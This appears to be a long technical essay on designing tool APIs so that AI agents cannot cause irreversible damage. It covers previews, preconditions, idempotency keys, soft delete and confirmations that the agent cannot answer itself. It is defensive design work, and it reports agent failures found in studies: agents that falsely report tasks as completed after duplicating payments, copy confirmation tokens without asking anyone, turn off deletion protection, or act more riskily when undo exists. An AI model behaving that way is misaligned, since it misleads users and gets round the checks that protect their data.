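If a host skips a confirmation prompt because a tool's label says the action can be undone for 48 hours, a wrong label can lead to data loss. The provider therefore has to guarantee the undo period by building it into the service, and the deployer needs some evidence that it works, such as a test deletion followed by a restore. A label that only makes the host add a prompt for permanent actions doesn't need this guarantee, because an error wastes only a little of the user's time.

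Trofimov and Novikov want providers to declare much more at the boundary between agent and tool, including how to reverse an action. They also want these declarations to distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. This would improve on a single true-or-false value, because an agent that tries to reverse an action with no true inverse can make things worse.

### What happened to the proposals for new annotations

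By March 2026, developers had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Several concerned secrets, unsafe output and trust. The most developed proposal, from GitHub and OpenAI, would label the data in a tool's response as well as the tool itself. Dumbris explains that under this proposal, a session's sensitivity could rise as the agent read private data but could never fall.

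The idea that most directly addresses irreversible actions, a field named reversibleHint, came from a discussion thread that month. According to Dumbris, it would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner had asked what a host would do differently under another proposal. That question has a good answer for reversibleHint, since a host that trusted the server could let an agent move files to the trash freely and interrupt the user only for permanent deletions.

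A Tool Annotations Interest Group formed to consider the proposals together, with Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, tasks the group with collecting use cases and reviewing old and new annotations. The charter lists tools/resolve among the drafts for discussion and includes the question of whether the protocol needs a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary. The group can only make recommendations, and any change to the specification still has to go through the formal process.

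None of this had changed the standard by late 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of revisions in the July specification, doesn't mention tool annotations, and the schema still has the same four hints and defaults. In late November, the project's index of accepted and final proposals didn't include tools/resolve or any of the five proposals from March.

In the meantime, providers can experiment with a tool definition's _meta field, which holds custom information. A hosting company could use it to state that deletions take effect after 48 hours. Host applications that the company builds or configures itself could act on this, but an off-the-shelf one would ignore a field it didn't recognise.

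## Previews, validation and protection against repeated or outdated requests

A preview shows what a particular call would do, before anything changes, whereas a tool's annotation is the same for every call. The effect of a call depends on the data as well as the tool, so usually only the service can work it out. The service can also refuse a call if the data has changed since the agent looked at it, and recognise a call it has already carried out.

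### Four kinds of dry run

Providers often call a preview a "dry run", but they use the term for checks that differ greatly in what they can catch.

Some dry runs check only permissions. EC2, the virtual server rental service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an API that accepts a DryRun parameter. AWS's *dryRun* defines it as a check on whether the caller has the required permissions. The API returns a DryRunOperation error if the caller has them and an UnauthorizedOperation error if not. An agent with permission to shut down a server would therefore get DryRunOperation even if it had chosen the wrong server.

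A request that passes this permissions check can still fail, although AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* says DryRunOperation means the request would have succeeded. The same list includes errors unrelated to permissions, such as those for accounts that have reached their server limit and machines with no capacity left. AWS's encryption key service also has a check called DryRun, but it is broader and reports invalid parameters too.

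A second kind validates the request. Google's *Change validation*, an API design guideline, describes a field named validate_only. A request with this field set must pass the same permission checks and validation as a live one, and must fail if the service determines that the live one would fail. The response should match the live response, apart from values such as an automatically generated ID. This can catch a missing field or a misspelled region, but not a valid request that is a bad idea. The response may not help much either, because validating a deletion returns an empty response if a successful deletion normally does.

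Agent builders can do some validation without the service's help. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks shell commands before they run. In a test of 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from checking command options against help texts, which don't always list every option. The program would not catch a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder.

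Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers a third kind of preview. It processes a dry run like a real request, except that it doesn't store the result. It fills in default values, applies the organisation's policies, merges the change with the existing object and returns the object it would have stored. A dry run requires the same permission as the real change, so a deployer can't use Kubernetes permissions to let an agent preview a change but not make it.

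Kubernetes stores a description of what should be running, and programs called controllers start or stop software to match it. Knative, an add-on for running applications on Kubernetes, warns that during a dry run the controllers do nothing, no software starts and nothing contacts external systems. A configuration that names a nonexistent program could therefore pass. The Kubernetes command-line tool also has a client mode for dry runs, which only prints the object that the tool would send, according to *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes design document for dry runs.

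The most informative kind of preview lists all the effects an action would have. Terraform, for example, manages servers and databases through configuration files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of the existing objects, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make them match. A reader can see, for instance, that Terraform would replace one database and delete two servers.

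Even this list can be inaccurate, because some values aren't known until Terraform makes the changes. In an example from HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan*, the plan listed two changes but Terraform made only one. Agent First CLI's *Signal Danger*, part of a set of design principles for command-line tools, also notes that a plan's machine-readable output marks a server for deletion but doesn't record whether the deletion is irreversible.

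### Tying the preview to the action

A preview is of limited use if the service can then do something different from what it showed. Terraform can save a plan to a file, and the apply command can then carry out the operations in that file. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when given a saved plan, even one that deletes things, because it treats passing the file as approval. An agent that can both create and apply plans can therefore approve its own.

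Terraform rejects a saved plan that is out of date. It keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages, with a serial number that increases each time it saves a new version. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* (kansberry), the plan file contains the serial number of the record it started from. If the latest record has a different number, Terraform won't apply the plan. A manual change on the cloud provider's website doesn't update this record, so the serial number alone probably wouldn't reveal it.

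A web service can provide similar protection with a token:

1. The agent sends the operation and its arguments to the service as a preview request.
2. The service finds the objects that the operation would affect. It saves the caller's identity, the arguments, the list of objects and their current versions under a random token that expires after, say, ten minutes.
3. The service returns the number of objects, some or all of their names, and the token.
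4. The agent sends the real request with the token.
5. The service checks that the token is unused and unexpired, that the caller and arguments match, and that the same objects are still at the same versions. If any check fails, it changes nothing and the agent has to request a new preview.

The preview has to come from the service's own data, not from the agent's description of what it intends to do. Otherwise the preview would repeat the agent's mistake.

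### A bulk delete that matches 12,000 records

Previews are most obviously useful for bulk deletion, because a short filter can match far more than its author expects. Google's *Criteria-based delete* advises most APIs not to offer deletion by filter. If an API offers it, the request format must include a field named force. Unless the caller sets this field to true, the service must delete nothing and return a count of the matching items and a sample of their names. Leaving out force therefore produces a preview. This default is safer than that of validate_only, where leaving the field out makes the change.

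Suppose a developer imported 12 test customers on 3 March and asks an agent to delete them. The agent filters for customers whose source is "import". It doesn't know that the company also imported its real customers when it changed software the year before. With tokens added to Google's design, the preview might return:

```json
{
  "purge_count": 12000,
  "purge_sample": [
    "customers/hillside-dental",
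    "customers/moreno-bakery"
  ],
  "confirm_token": "q7Wd-52xe-Lr09",
  "expires_in_seconds": 600
}
```

The agent expected 12 records, so the count should stop it. The agent then adds the date to the filter, and a second preview lists the 12 test customers. It can't use the first token with the new filter because the arguments have changed. If a salesperson turns one of the test customers into a real account before the agent sends the final request, that record's version changes and the service refuses the deletion.

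An agent that ignored the count could still send the first token back and delete all 12,000. The service can make this less likely by requiring an expected count in the preview request. The agent would enter 12, and the service would issue no token because the numbers don't match. The agent could try again with 12,000, so the provider might also require a person to approve any preview above a limit, such as 100 records.

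The sample is good at revealing large errors but poor at revealing small ones. Google suggests a sample of about 100 names. Here only 12 of the 12,000 records are test customers, so almost every name in the sample would belong to a real business. But suppose the filter had matched 11,988 test customers and 12 real ones. A random sample of 100 would include at least one real customer only about 10% of the time:

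1 − (1 − 100/12,000)¹² ≈ 0.10.

For a small deletion, the service should list every record. For a large one, it could group the records, for instance by whether the customer has ever paid an invoice. Google also allows the count to be an estimate, which can distinguish 12 records from 12,000 but not from 13.

A preview option that doesn't work is more dangerous than none. Google Cloud has two methods of the same name for purging user events, one for catalogs and one for data stores. According to its documentation, a request to the catalog method with the force field set to false returns only a count. The *Method* reference page for the data store version also lists force, but notes that it is "currently not supported", and every request permanently deletes the matching events. An agent that had learned from the catalog method could therefore erase data while trying to preview the deletion.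 A service that can't honour a preview option should reject any request that uses it.

### Changes between the check and the action

Other people and programs can change the data while an agent reads a preview and decides what to do, so the agent may act on conditions that no longer hold. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this problem in language-model agents, using 66 realistic tasks. An attacker could, for example, replace a configuration file after the agent had checked it but before the agent used it. The study tested rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes and fusing tools. Together, these countermeasures still left vulnerabilities in 8% of the agents' runs, down from 12%.

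A service can protect its own data from outdated requests with a precondition, a requirement that it checks when it makes the change. HTTP's standard method uses a version label called an ETag, which the server sends when a client reads an object. The client sends the label back with its change in the If-Match header. If the object now has a different label, the server rejects the request with the error "412 Precondition Failed". Kubernetes does the same with a field named resourceVersion and returns "409 Conflict" when an update is out of date.

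For example, an agent reads that a website runs on three servers and decides to increase the number to five. Before the agent sends the change, an engineer raises the number to ten to handle a surge in traffic. The agent's update would now halve the website's capacity. A precondition that the number has not changed makes the service reject the update, so the agent has to read the new number before trying again.

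The check and the change have to be a single step. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 infrastructure operations on a Postgres database, such as deleting a file or granting a role. In one set of tests, they placed another program's change exactly between the check and the write. A separate check followed by an ordinary write then led to unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. With random timing, the separate check failed at most 0.2% of the time, so a provider could easily miss this fault in testing and discover it only in production.

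Preconditions can also block safe changes. In the forced-timing trials where the other program's change was harmless, such as a new entry in an audit field, a version check blocked 80% of the agent's writes. Checking only the relevant facts, such as whether a file had passed validation, blocked none. Both methods prevented every unsafe write that the researchers' written conditions covered. In five further tests, those conditions did not cover the danger, and the version check caught three of the five while the check on specific facts caught none. The two that the version check missed involved changes in separate tables, such as a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, which left the file's own version unchanged.

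A version check is the better default for a provider that isn't sure which facts matter. If harmless changes are frequent, checking specific facts will interrupt less work, but the provider has to write the conditions carefully and include related tables.

It also matters whether the model or the software around it keeps track of the version label. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. When the software kept the number instead, there were no unsafe writes under the same conditions. Larger models probably copy more reliably, but the MCP server or host can easily store the label itself. Random labels would also make an accidental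 match very unlikely.

Some arguments also act as preconditions. An edit that quotes the text it replaces fails if that text is gone, whereas an edit to line 40 changes whatever is now on line 40. Althoubi tested both forms on 640 code edits. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without reporting an error, while edits that quoted existing text failed without corrupting the file.

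### Retrying a payment that timed out

Preconditions protect against outdated requests. Repeated requests are a separate problem, which usually starts with a lost reply. Suppose a shop's agent sends a request to charge a customer $80 for an order and gets a timeout. The payment service may never have received the request, or it may have charged the card and lost the connection before replying. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the shop may not get paid.

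An idempotency key solves this. It is an identifier for one intended action, which the caller sends with every attempt at that action. The service saves the key and the arguments before it charges the card, and adds the result afterwards. Several requests might then go as follows:

| Request | Key | Amount | What the service does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | order-4417 | $80 | Charges the card, but the reply gets lost |
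| Retry | order-4417 | $80 | Returns the saved result without charging again |
| Same key, new amount | order-4417 | $90 | Rejects the request |
| Retry with a new key | order-4417-retry | $80 | Charges the card a second time |

The service rejects the $90 request because returning the saved result would suggest that the customer had paid $90, and charging the card would add a second payment to the first. EC2, which calls the key a client token, returns the error IdempotentParameterMismatch in this situation.

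Careful agents can avoid some duplicates without keys by checking whether the first attempt worked. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, using 25,930 runs of nine recent models on six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. When a write had succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it only 0.5% of the time, because they usually checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way and took effect later, they duplicated it 56% of the time. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

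Li also proves that lookups can't solve the problem of late requests. When a request without a key times out, it may never have arrived, or it may still take effect after a delay *δ*. Every lookup returns the same answer in both cases until the late request takes effect and becomes visible. An agent that always gets the job done within time *T* when the request never arrived must resend it within *T*. If *δ* is longer than *T* plus the time a completed write takes to show up in lookups, the agent will also resend the request when the original is only late, and the customer will pay twice.

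Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In tests with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy of waiting up to an hour before checking completed every action exactly once in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. When every write accepted an idempotency key, agents achieved this in 92% of runs and took about one minute.

Four of the models also worked with a version of the services that accepted keys on every write. They attached keys in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried.

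Providers can prevent the first of these errors by making the key a required argument. To prevent the second, Li suggests that the host keep one key for each intended action and replace any new key that the model invents for a retry. A service could instead treat requests with identical arguments as repeats, but it would block a customer who wanted to buy the same item twice.

Users can't rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

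The Model Context Protocol does not directly enforce idempotency, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026. The protocol leaves this to the underlying message format and queues, so client-side developers are responsible for it and may implement it badly or overlook it. Setting `idempotentHint` to true doesn't make repeated requests safe, so a provider has to add an idempotency key to the tool's arguments and write the code that recognises it.

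### What a mandatory token solves

An agent can skip an optional preview. In Google's design for bulk deletion, for example, it can do this by setting `force` to true in its first request. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for business software. Agents may skip the preview for some changes, but not for irreversible ones or those with wide effects, such as publishing content to every store in a chain. A mandatory token enforces this kind of rule because the service rejects any real request that doesn't follow a preview.

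But the token doesn't show that anyone considered the preview. *Signal Danger* recommends one-time tokens but acknowledges that an agent can copy one into the next call without reasoning about the danger. It therefore advises having a person or a separate program inspect the preview before passing the token on.

There is little direct evidence on whether agents heed previews. In the most relevant study, Zheng and colleagues tested what four small models did after a service blocked an unsafe change. When the models learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, they tried the change again 48.2% of the time. With current data, this fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the models also learned that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were given the condition and its current value. This suggests that a preview should state the problem explicitly,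 for example "this deletes 11,988 customers who have paid invoices". The study doesn't establish how often a model would stop on seeing 12,000 in a preview, since a preview doesn't indicate that the model's plan is wrong.

Previews can also be wrong when the preview and the real operation run different code, because a developer may update one and forget the other. Kubernetes reduces this risk by using the same code for both until the final step. A token helps if the service saves the list of affected objects and limits the real request to them, but it helps much less if the service runs the filter again and trusts the new result. The list must include anything the service deletes automatically along with the chosen objects, such as a deleted customer's orders.

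A token can't help with effects outside the service. Deleting 12 customers might send a notice to a mailing company, which then deletes its own records of them. The preview can't send that notice, because doing so could cause the deletion. Kubernetes has a similar problem with plug-ins that act on other systems. It rejects a dry run that would trigger one unless the plug-in's developer has declared it safe for dry runs. The service could still list the customers to be deleted, name the mailing company as a recipient and mark the effects there as unknown.

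## Making operations reversible by default

Even with good previews and preconditions, an agent will sometimes carry out the wrong operation. The damage then depends on whether anyone can reverse that operation. The provider has to make this possible beforehand, since deleted data can rarely be recovered without a copy.

### What it means to reverse an operation

According to *POLAR* (2026), classical planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal, treats an action as reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) requires an inverse action that exactly undoes the effect. Neither definition specifies who can perform the reversal, how long they have or what resources it requires.

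A tool provider needs to define reversibility for a particular state, person, period and maximum cost. An operation is reversible if, at any time within that period, the person can return the state to what it would have been without the operation, using only calls they are already allowed to make and without exceeding the maximum cost.

The answer can change with any of the four. If an agent cancels a meeting by mistake, the organiser can restore the calendar entry but not the afternoon of a guest who read the cancellation and booked something else. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024), customers could restore deleted files themselves, but a customer who had deleted a whole bucket (a container for files) had to contact Google first. The time limit also varies widely. Gmail allows 30 seconds to undo a sent message, while Google Calendar keeps deleted events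 for 30 days, as miclchen notes in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*

A mistaken deletion can cause a long outage even when nearly all the data is backed up. In April 2022, the software company Atlassian tried to remove an old app from its customers' sites. Its deletion API accepted identifiers for apps or for entire sites, and one team had mistakenly given another the site identifiers. According to Atlassian (2022), the script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. The company had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had never automated the recovery of so many sites at once, and some customers waited up to 14 days.

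*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A tool's name often doesn't show whether it meets these requirements. In one of the paper's tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor wasn't recovered in any of the three browsers.

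Their attempt to label real tools shows how much depends on these assumptions. Their draft registry of 536 tools classed 31 as restorable. One of the two researchers then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including all 31, and classed only two as restorable. The researcher did most of this review by approving ratings that an AI had proposed.

### Soft delete

Soft delete means marking data as deleted while keeping it restorable for a set time. Google's *Soft delete*, an API design guideline, requires the Delete method to mark the record and return the updated version instead of an empty response. After an agent deletes a customer, the response might be:

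```json
{
  "name": "customers/hillside-dental",
  "state": "DELETED",
  "delete_time": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "purge_time": "2026-12-31T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The agent can therefore tell the user how long they have to change their mind. It can restore the record by calling Undelete with the same name.

Restoring a soft-deleted record brings back its contents. It doesn't undo what happened while the record was missing, which matters if the agent deleted the address of a live website. It also doesn't bring back related records, such as a deleted customer's orders, unless the service soft-deletes and restores those too.

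Soft delete can confuse an agent as well. Lists leave out deleted records by default, so an agent might conclude that a customer record never existed and try to create it. The service will reject the request because the deleted record still uses the name. An error message that mentions Undelete would help.

### Versions, drafts and staged changes

Soft delete doesn't help when an agent overwrites a good document with a bad one. To undo that, the service has to keep the earlier version. But version history may not protect against deletion, because some systems remove an item's history along with the item. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its book on running reliable services, reports that revision history helped with some corrupted data but not with most accidental deletions.

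Restoring an old version can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit to a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped for a person to decide. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. A restore call should therefore specify the change it reverses, and the service should reject the call if newer work would be lost.

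An e-mail tool can save a draft instead of sending the message. Until someone sends the draft, deleting it undoes the whole operation. In miclchen's example, a recruiting agent leaves 17 drafts, tentative interviews and other pending changes after a work session, and a person reviews them in an estimated three to five minutes. The main danger is that the agent treats a draft as sent and writes a follow-up that mentions it. A tool named create_draft that returns "saved, not sent" makes this less likely.

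Staged changes apply the same idea to a whole system. Abdelwahab describes how a Railway user can collect several changes, review them and discard some before deploying the rest. Nothing needs to be reversed before deployment, but the staging area can't restore anything afterwards. As with Terraform's saved plans, an agent with permission to deploy can approve its own changes.

### Deletion protection and compensating actions

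Some services offer deletion protection, a setting that rejects every deletion until a separate call turns it off. It can't restore anything already deleted, and an agent that reads the error can turn the setting off and try again unless that call requires a permission the agent lacks.

Other operations have no inverse but have a compensating action, which makes up for the effect. For example, a refund returns the customer's money but not any overdraft fee they paid in the meantime. Database designers have used this idea since the 1980s in sagas, which pair each step of a long process with a compensating action to run if a later step fails.

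*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives an example of an operation that can't be reversed. An agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly halts the process, but the user forfeits the deposit, and no later call can recover it. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the software should have let the user choose between losing the money and sharing the data.

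They also want the token that authorises the original step to include the compensating action. If the action is only in the first agent's plan, another company's agent won't have it when something goes wrong.

Letting the agent work out a remedy by itself would be risky. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) ran the same tasks with and without a fault in which the service made the change but its reply got lost. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run had succeeded, they handled the faulty one correctly only 46.7% of the time, and many repeated the action. The main study used two small Llama models, but newer commercial models also did worse when the fault occurred.

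### The parity rule

All these protections fail if another route to the same operation lacks them. Providers should therefore give every interface to an operation the same protection as the most protected one.

On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted a storage volume through the API and then found that it held their production data. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer explains that two volumes were attached at the same place, which kept the database from starting. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The customer didn't mention an agent, so this may have been a human mistake.

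The employee also pointed out that the API documentation described the deletion as permanent. The documentation was accurate, but a customer who had learned about the 48-hour window from the dashboard could easily assume that it applied everywhere. When the interfaces to an operation have different recovery windows, a customer can count only on the shortest, which at Railway was the API's window of zero hours.

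The most reliable way to follow the rule is to put the delay in the code that every interface calls, or in the storage system underneath, so that new interfaces are protected from the start. Google reports that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code they didn't know well, and it recommends building soft delete into the storage service so that new code can't easily bypass it.

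Some scripts, such as a test that creates and removes hundreds of databases an hour, have a good reason to delete things immediately. The provider could let customers mark a database as temporary when they create it, so that deleting it takes effect immediately. This is safer than an option on the delete call, because an agent could add that option when deleting a production database.

### How long to keep deleted data

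A recovery window helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Let *T* be the time between a deletion and the moment somebody notices it. If restoring is quick, the chance of recovery with a window *w* is the share of mistaken deletions noticed within it:

*R*(*w*) = P(*T* ≤ *w*).

Suppose that half of a company's mistaken deletions affect data that people use every day, and that people notice these after 12 hours on average. The other half affect data that people rarely use, such as last year's tax records, and take an average of 20 days to notice. These numbers are invented. If the chance of noticing stays constant over time within each group, then with *w* in days:

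*R*(*w*) = ½(1 − e^(−*w*/0.5)) + ½(1 − e^(−*w*/20)).

| Window | Data in daily use | Rarely used data | All deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| 30 days | nearly 100% | 78% | 89% |

A 48-hour window is long enough to undo most deletions that stop a business from working, but few of those that go unnoticed at first. It can also run out over a weekend. Google's experience suggests that longer windows, commonly 15 to 60 days, are worthwhile. Most of the data problems and account hijackings Google sees come to light within 60 days, and its hardest recoveries involved slow corruption or deletion that went unnoticed for weeks or months.

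The window also has to leave time for the restoration. Restoring a billion files from Google Cloud's storage takes about four days at the 2024 rate of about 10 million files an hour. With a seven-day window, somebody would have to notice the deletion within three days, which lowers the chance of recovery in the invented example from 65% to 57%.

Providers can also e-mail owners about deletions so that they notice sooner, as Railway does for dashboard deletions. This is especially useful when an agent made the deletion, since the owner may not know about it.

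Like read-only mode, soft delete will protect more people if it is on by default. Google Cloud turned it on for all existing storage buckets, with a seven-day retention window. Customers can extend the window to 90 days or disable soft delete. An agent shouldn't have permission to disable it or shorten the window.

### Keeping backups out of reach of the same call

Backups can't restore a database if the call that deletes the database also deletes them, as seemed to happen at PocketOS. Live copies don't protect against deletion either, because the system that keeps them in sync copies the deletion to all of them.

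Deleting a database should therefore not delete its backups, and deleting the backups should require a different permission. Railway now also delays deleting backups. Backups should stay recoverable for longer than the deleted database, because if both recovery windows ended at the same time, a customer who missed one deadline would miss both.

Customers also need a way to ask for help. Atlassian's script deleted contact details along with the sites, and the support form required the address of a working site, so most affected customers couldn't use it to report that their site was gone.

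### Limits of undo

A recovery window covers only the kind of object it was built for. After Railway recovered PocketOS's data, a customer called docrocket-mad asked for similar help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Somebody had run DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a database command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The command erased the bookings, customers and financial records of a children's science education business.

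The reply marked as the solution explained that the volume was intact. Railway's safeguards covered deleting a volume, but the data was lost to a valid command run inside the database, and Railway couldn't reverse individual commands unless the customer had made backups. The customer was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's own log of changes.

An agent probably couldn't have fixed this with ROLLBACK, the command that cancels unfinished database changes. When Waghmare and Sufi tested ROLLBACK with a tool for SQLite, another database system, it had no effect because the tool made each change final before returning.

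The customer suggested that Railway's database template include a trigger to block destructive commands, or make automatic copies outside the database. Copies protect against more kinds of mistakes, since an agent can also ruin a table without dropping it, for instance by setting every price to zero. Frequent copies, or a log that can restore the database to any chosen minute, would make either kind of damage reversible.

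A call that permanently deletes data immediately brings back the danger that soft delete was meant to remove. In April 2026, Google added such a method, Expunge, to its soft-delete guideline. It works on live records as well as deleted ones, so an agent could use it without calling Delete first. The guideline requires a separate permission for Expunge, and agents should rarely have that permission.

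Providers can't leave such a method out, because privacy law may require them to erase data. European law, for example, gives people a right to have their personal data erased without undue delay in many circumstances. Google's chapter warns that long retention is impractical for services that guarantee prompt destruction, and Google Cloud describes its own soft-deletion stage as a brief recovery period. A provider can keep its normal recovery window for accidental deletions and handle erasure requests through a separate, staff-controlled process. It also needs a list of completed erasures, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring the data back.

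Storage costs grow with the length of the retention window. A service that deletes *d* gigabytes a day and keeps deleted data for *w* days stores an extra *d* × *w* gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes a day, a 30-day window adds 3,000 gigabytes and a 60-day window adds 6,000. In the invented example, the longer window would raise the chance of recovery from 89% to 98%, which is probably worth the money for customer records but not for temporary files.

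An undo window doesn't cover what other people have already seen or done. People may have read a chat message before it was deleted, and cancelling a call doesn't remove data that somebody has copied. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing undo by its consequences. "Restores the file on this computer but does not withdraw the published version" is more useful to an agent or a user than "reversible".

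### Does easy undo make agents careless?

People may try less hard to avoid mistakes they can easily reverse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that readily available rollbacks could weaken developers' incentives to build effective oversight and users' incentives to monitor their agents. It suggests charging for rollbacks through insurance premiums or deductibles. Bhatia and Neuman expect developers to let agents guess more often, because confirmation requests annoy users and failures seem to matter little. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this in working systems, and that researchers still dispute the similar claim that safety features such as seat belts make drivers take more risks.

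*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched. The action was irreversible in one version, while in another the tool's description said it could be undone and the agent also had a restore tool.

Several of the 13 models took more risks when they could undo the action. For example, when the request named one clear record and then an ambiguous one, four models acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. Acting sooner could be reasonable if the agent then told the user about the other match. But when the search showed one reservation but reported two, 11 of the 12 models that went ahead mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs. The newest Claude and GPT models weren't part of this test, and they were more careful in the irreversible version.

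Even if undo causes more mistakes, it can still reduce permanent losses. Suppose agents make *k* times as many mistaken deletions once undo is available. Permanent losses fall as long as

*k* < 1 / (1 − *R*(*w*)).

With the invented numbers above, mistakes would have to more than double to cancel the benefit of a 48-hour window, and increase about ninefold to cancel the benefit of a 30-day window. This calculation leaves out the disruption before each recovery, which would grow with the number of mistakes.

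It also assumes that people notice mistakes as quickly as before. An agent that acts on a guess and doesn't mention it makes the error harder to notice, so the provider should notify the owner directly instead of relying on the agent's report. Bhatia and Neuman also propose that every rollback leave a permanent mark on the record of the agent that caused it, as aviation safety programmes record near misses. A provider could start by counting restorations for each credential and telling the deployer when the number rises.

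## Confirmation and permission enforced by the service

Some operations can't be undone, such as paying a stranger or permanently erasing data, so a provider may want a person to approve them first. This approval offers little protection if the agent can give it. Services collect approvals in several ways, from an argument that the model fills in to a prompt on the user's phone.

### Who can answer the confirmation

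The simplest confirmation is a true-or-false argument. openapi-mcp's *Safety Features* describes one in a program that turns an existing API into MCP tools. When an agent calls a tool that uses PUT, POST or DELETE, the program returns the message "This action is irreversible. Proceed?" without carrying out the call. To go ahead, the agent repeats the call with `__confirmed` set to true. According to the documentation, agents should ask the user first, but the program can't check whether they did.

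A one-time token from a preview is slightly better, because the agent can get one only by requesting the preview. It can still copy the token into its next call without asking anyone. The other common channels involve a person, at least in principle:

| Channel | Who should answer | Could the agent supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false argument | The user, through the agent | Yes |
| Token from a preview | The agent | Yes, by copying it |
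| Prompt shown by the host | The user | Yes, if the host answers automatically or the agent can contact the service without the host |
| Page on the provider's site | The user, after logging in | Only if it can use a browser where the user is logged in, or log in itself |
| Separate device, such as a phone | The user | Only if it can operate the device or read the codes sent to it |

The last two are out-of-band confirmations, which are meant to send the approval through a channel the agent can't operate. They fail if the deployer has connected the agent to that channel. An agent that controls the user's browser can click "Approve" on a page, and one that reads the user's e-mail can find a code sent there. A provider can't know about these connections, so it should ask for something physical, such as a fingerprint or a touch on a security key, for its most dangerous operations.

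### What a credential permits

An agent doesn't need to confirm an operation that its credential doesn't permit. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, and a provider can also limit a credential to one environment or a short lifetime. Railway's four token types show how uneven these limits can be. The table combines Railway's *Public API* with Railway's *Scopes &amp; User Consent*:

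| Token | Resources | Environments | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach | All | Everything its owner may do |
| Workspace | One workspace | All in that workspace | No separate limit |
| Project | One project | One | No separate limit |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects that the user selects | All in the selection | Those of a viewer, member or admin |

Only the OAuth token comes with a choice of operations, and the choice is between roles.

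The roles still matter for deletion. In a Railway forum thread that brezzy1337 started after the API rejected a request to delete a service, a reply explains that an OAuth token needs an admin scope for deletions. Personal API tokens, which people paste into files where an agent may find them, bypass that check.

In a thread by mariocodesforfun, one customer wanted a read-only token for "a little more peace of mind" when using AI agents. An earlier reply there says that API tokens should inherit the access of the user who creates them. Railway's guide to locking down a production project describes an Editor role that can deploy and change settings but can't delete services or the project. As a workaround, a deployer could create a second user with that role and give the agent that user's token, after checking that the API refuses a deletion attempted with it.

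Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, while its API tokens work until somebody deletes them. The short lifetime makes an old access token in a forgotten file harmless, but it doesn't prevent mistakes during that hour. An application with a refresh token can also keep obtaining new access tokens without involving the user.

### Step-up authorization, message by message

Agents with narrow credentials will sometimes lack a permission they legitimately need. With step-up authorization, a service requires stronger or fresher proof of permission before a particular operation, so an agent can start with little access and request more when a task calls for it.

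Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the messages. Suppose an agent has a token that can only read storage volumes, and the model calls a tool named `delete_volume`:

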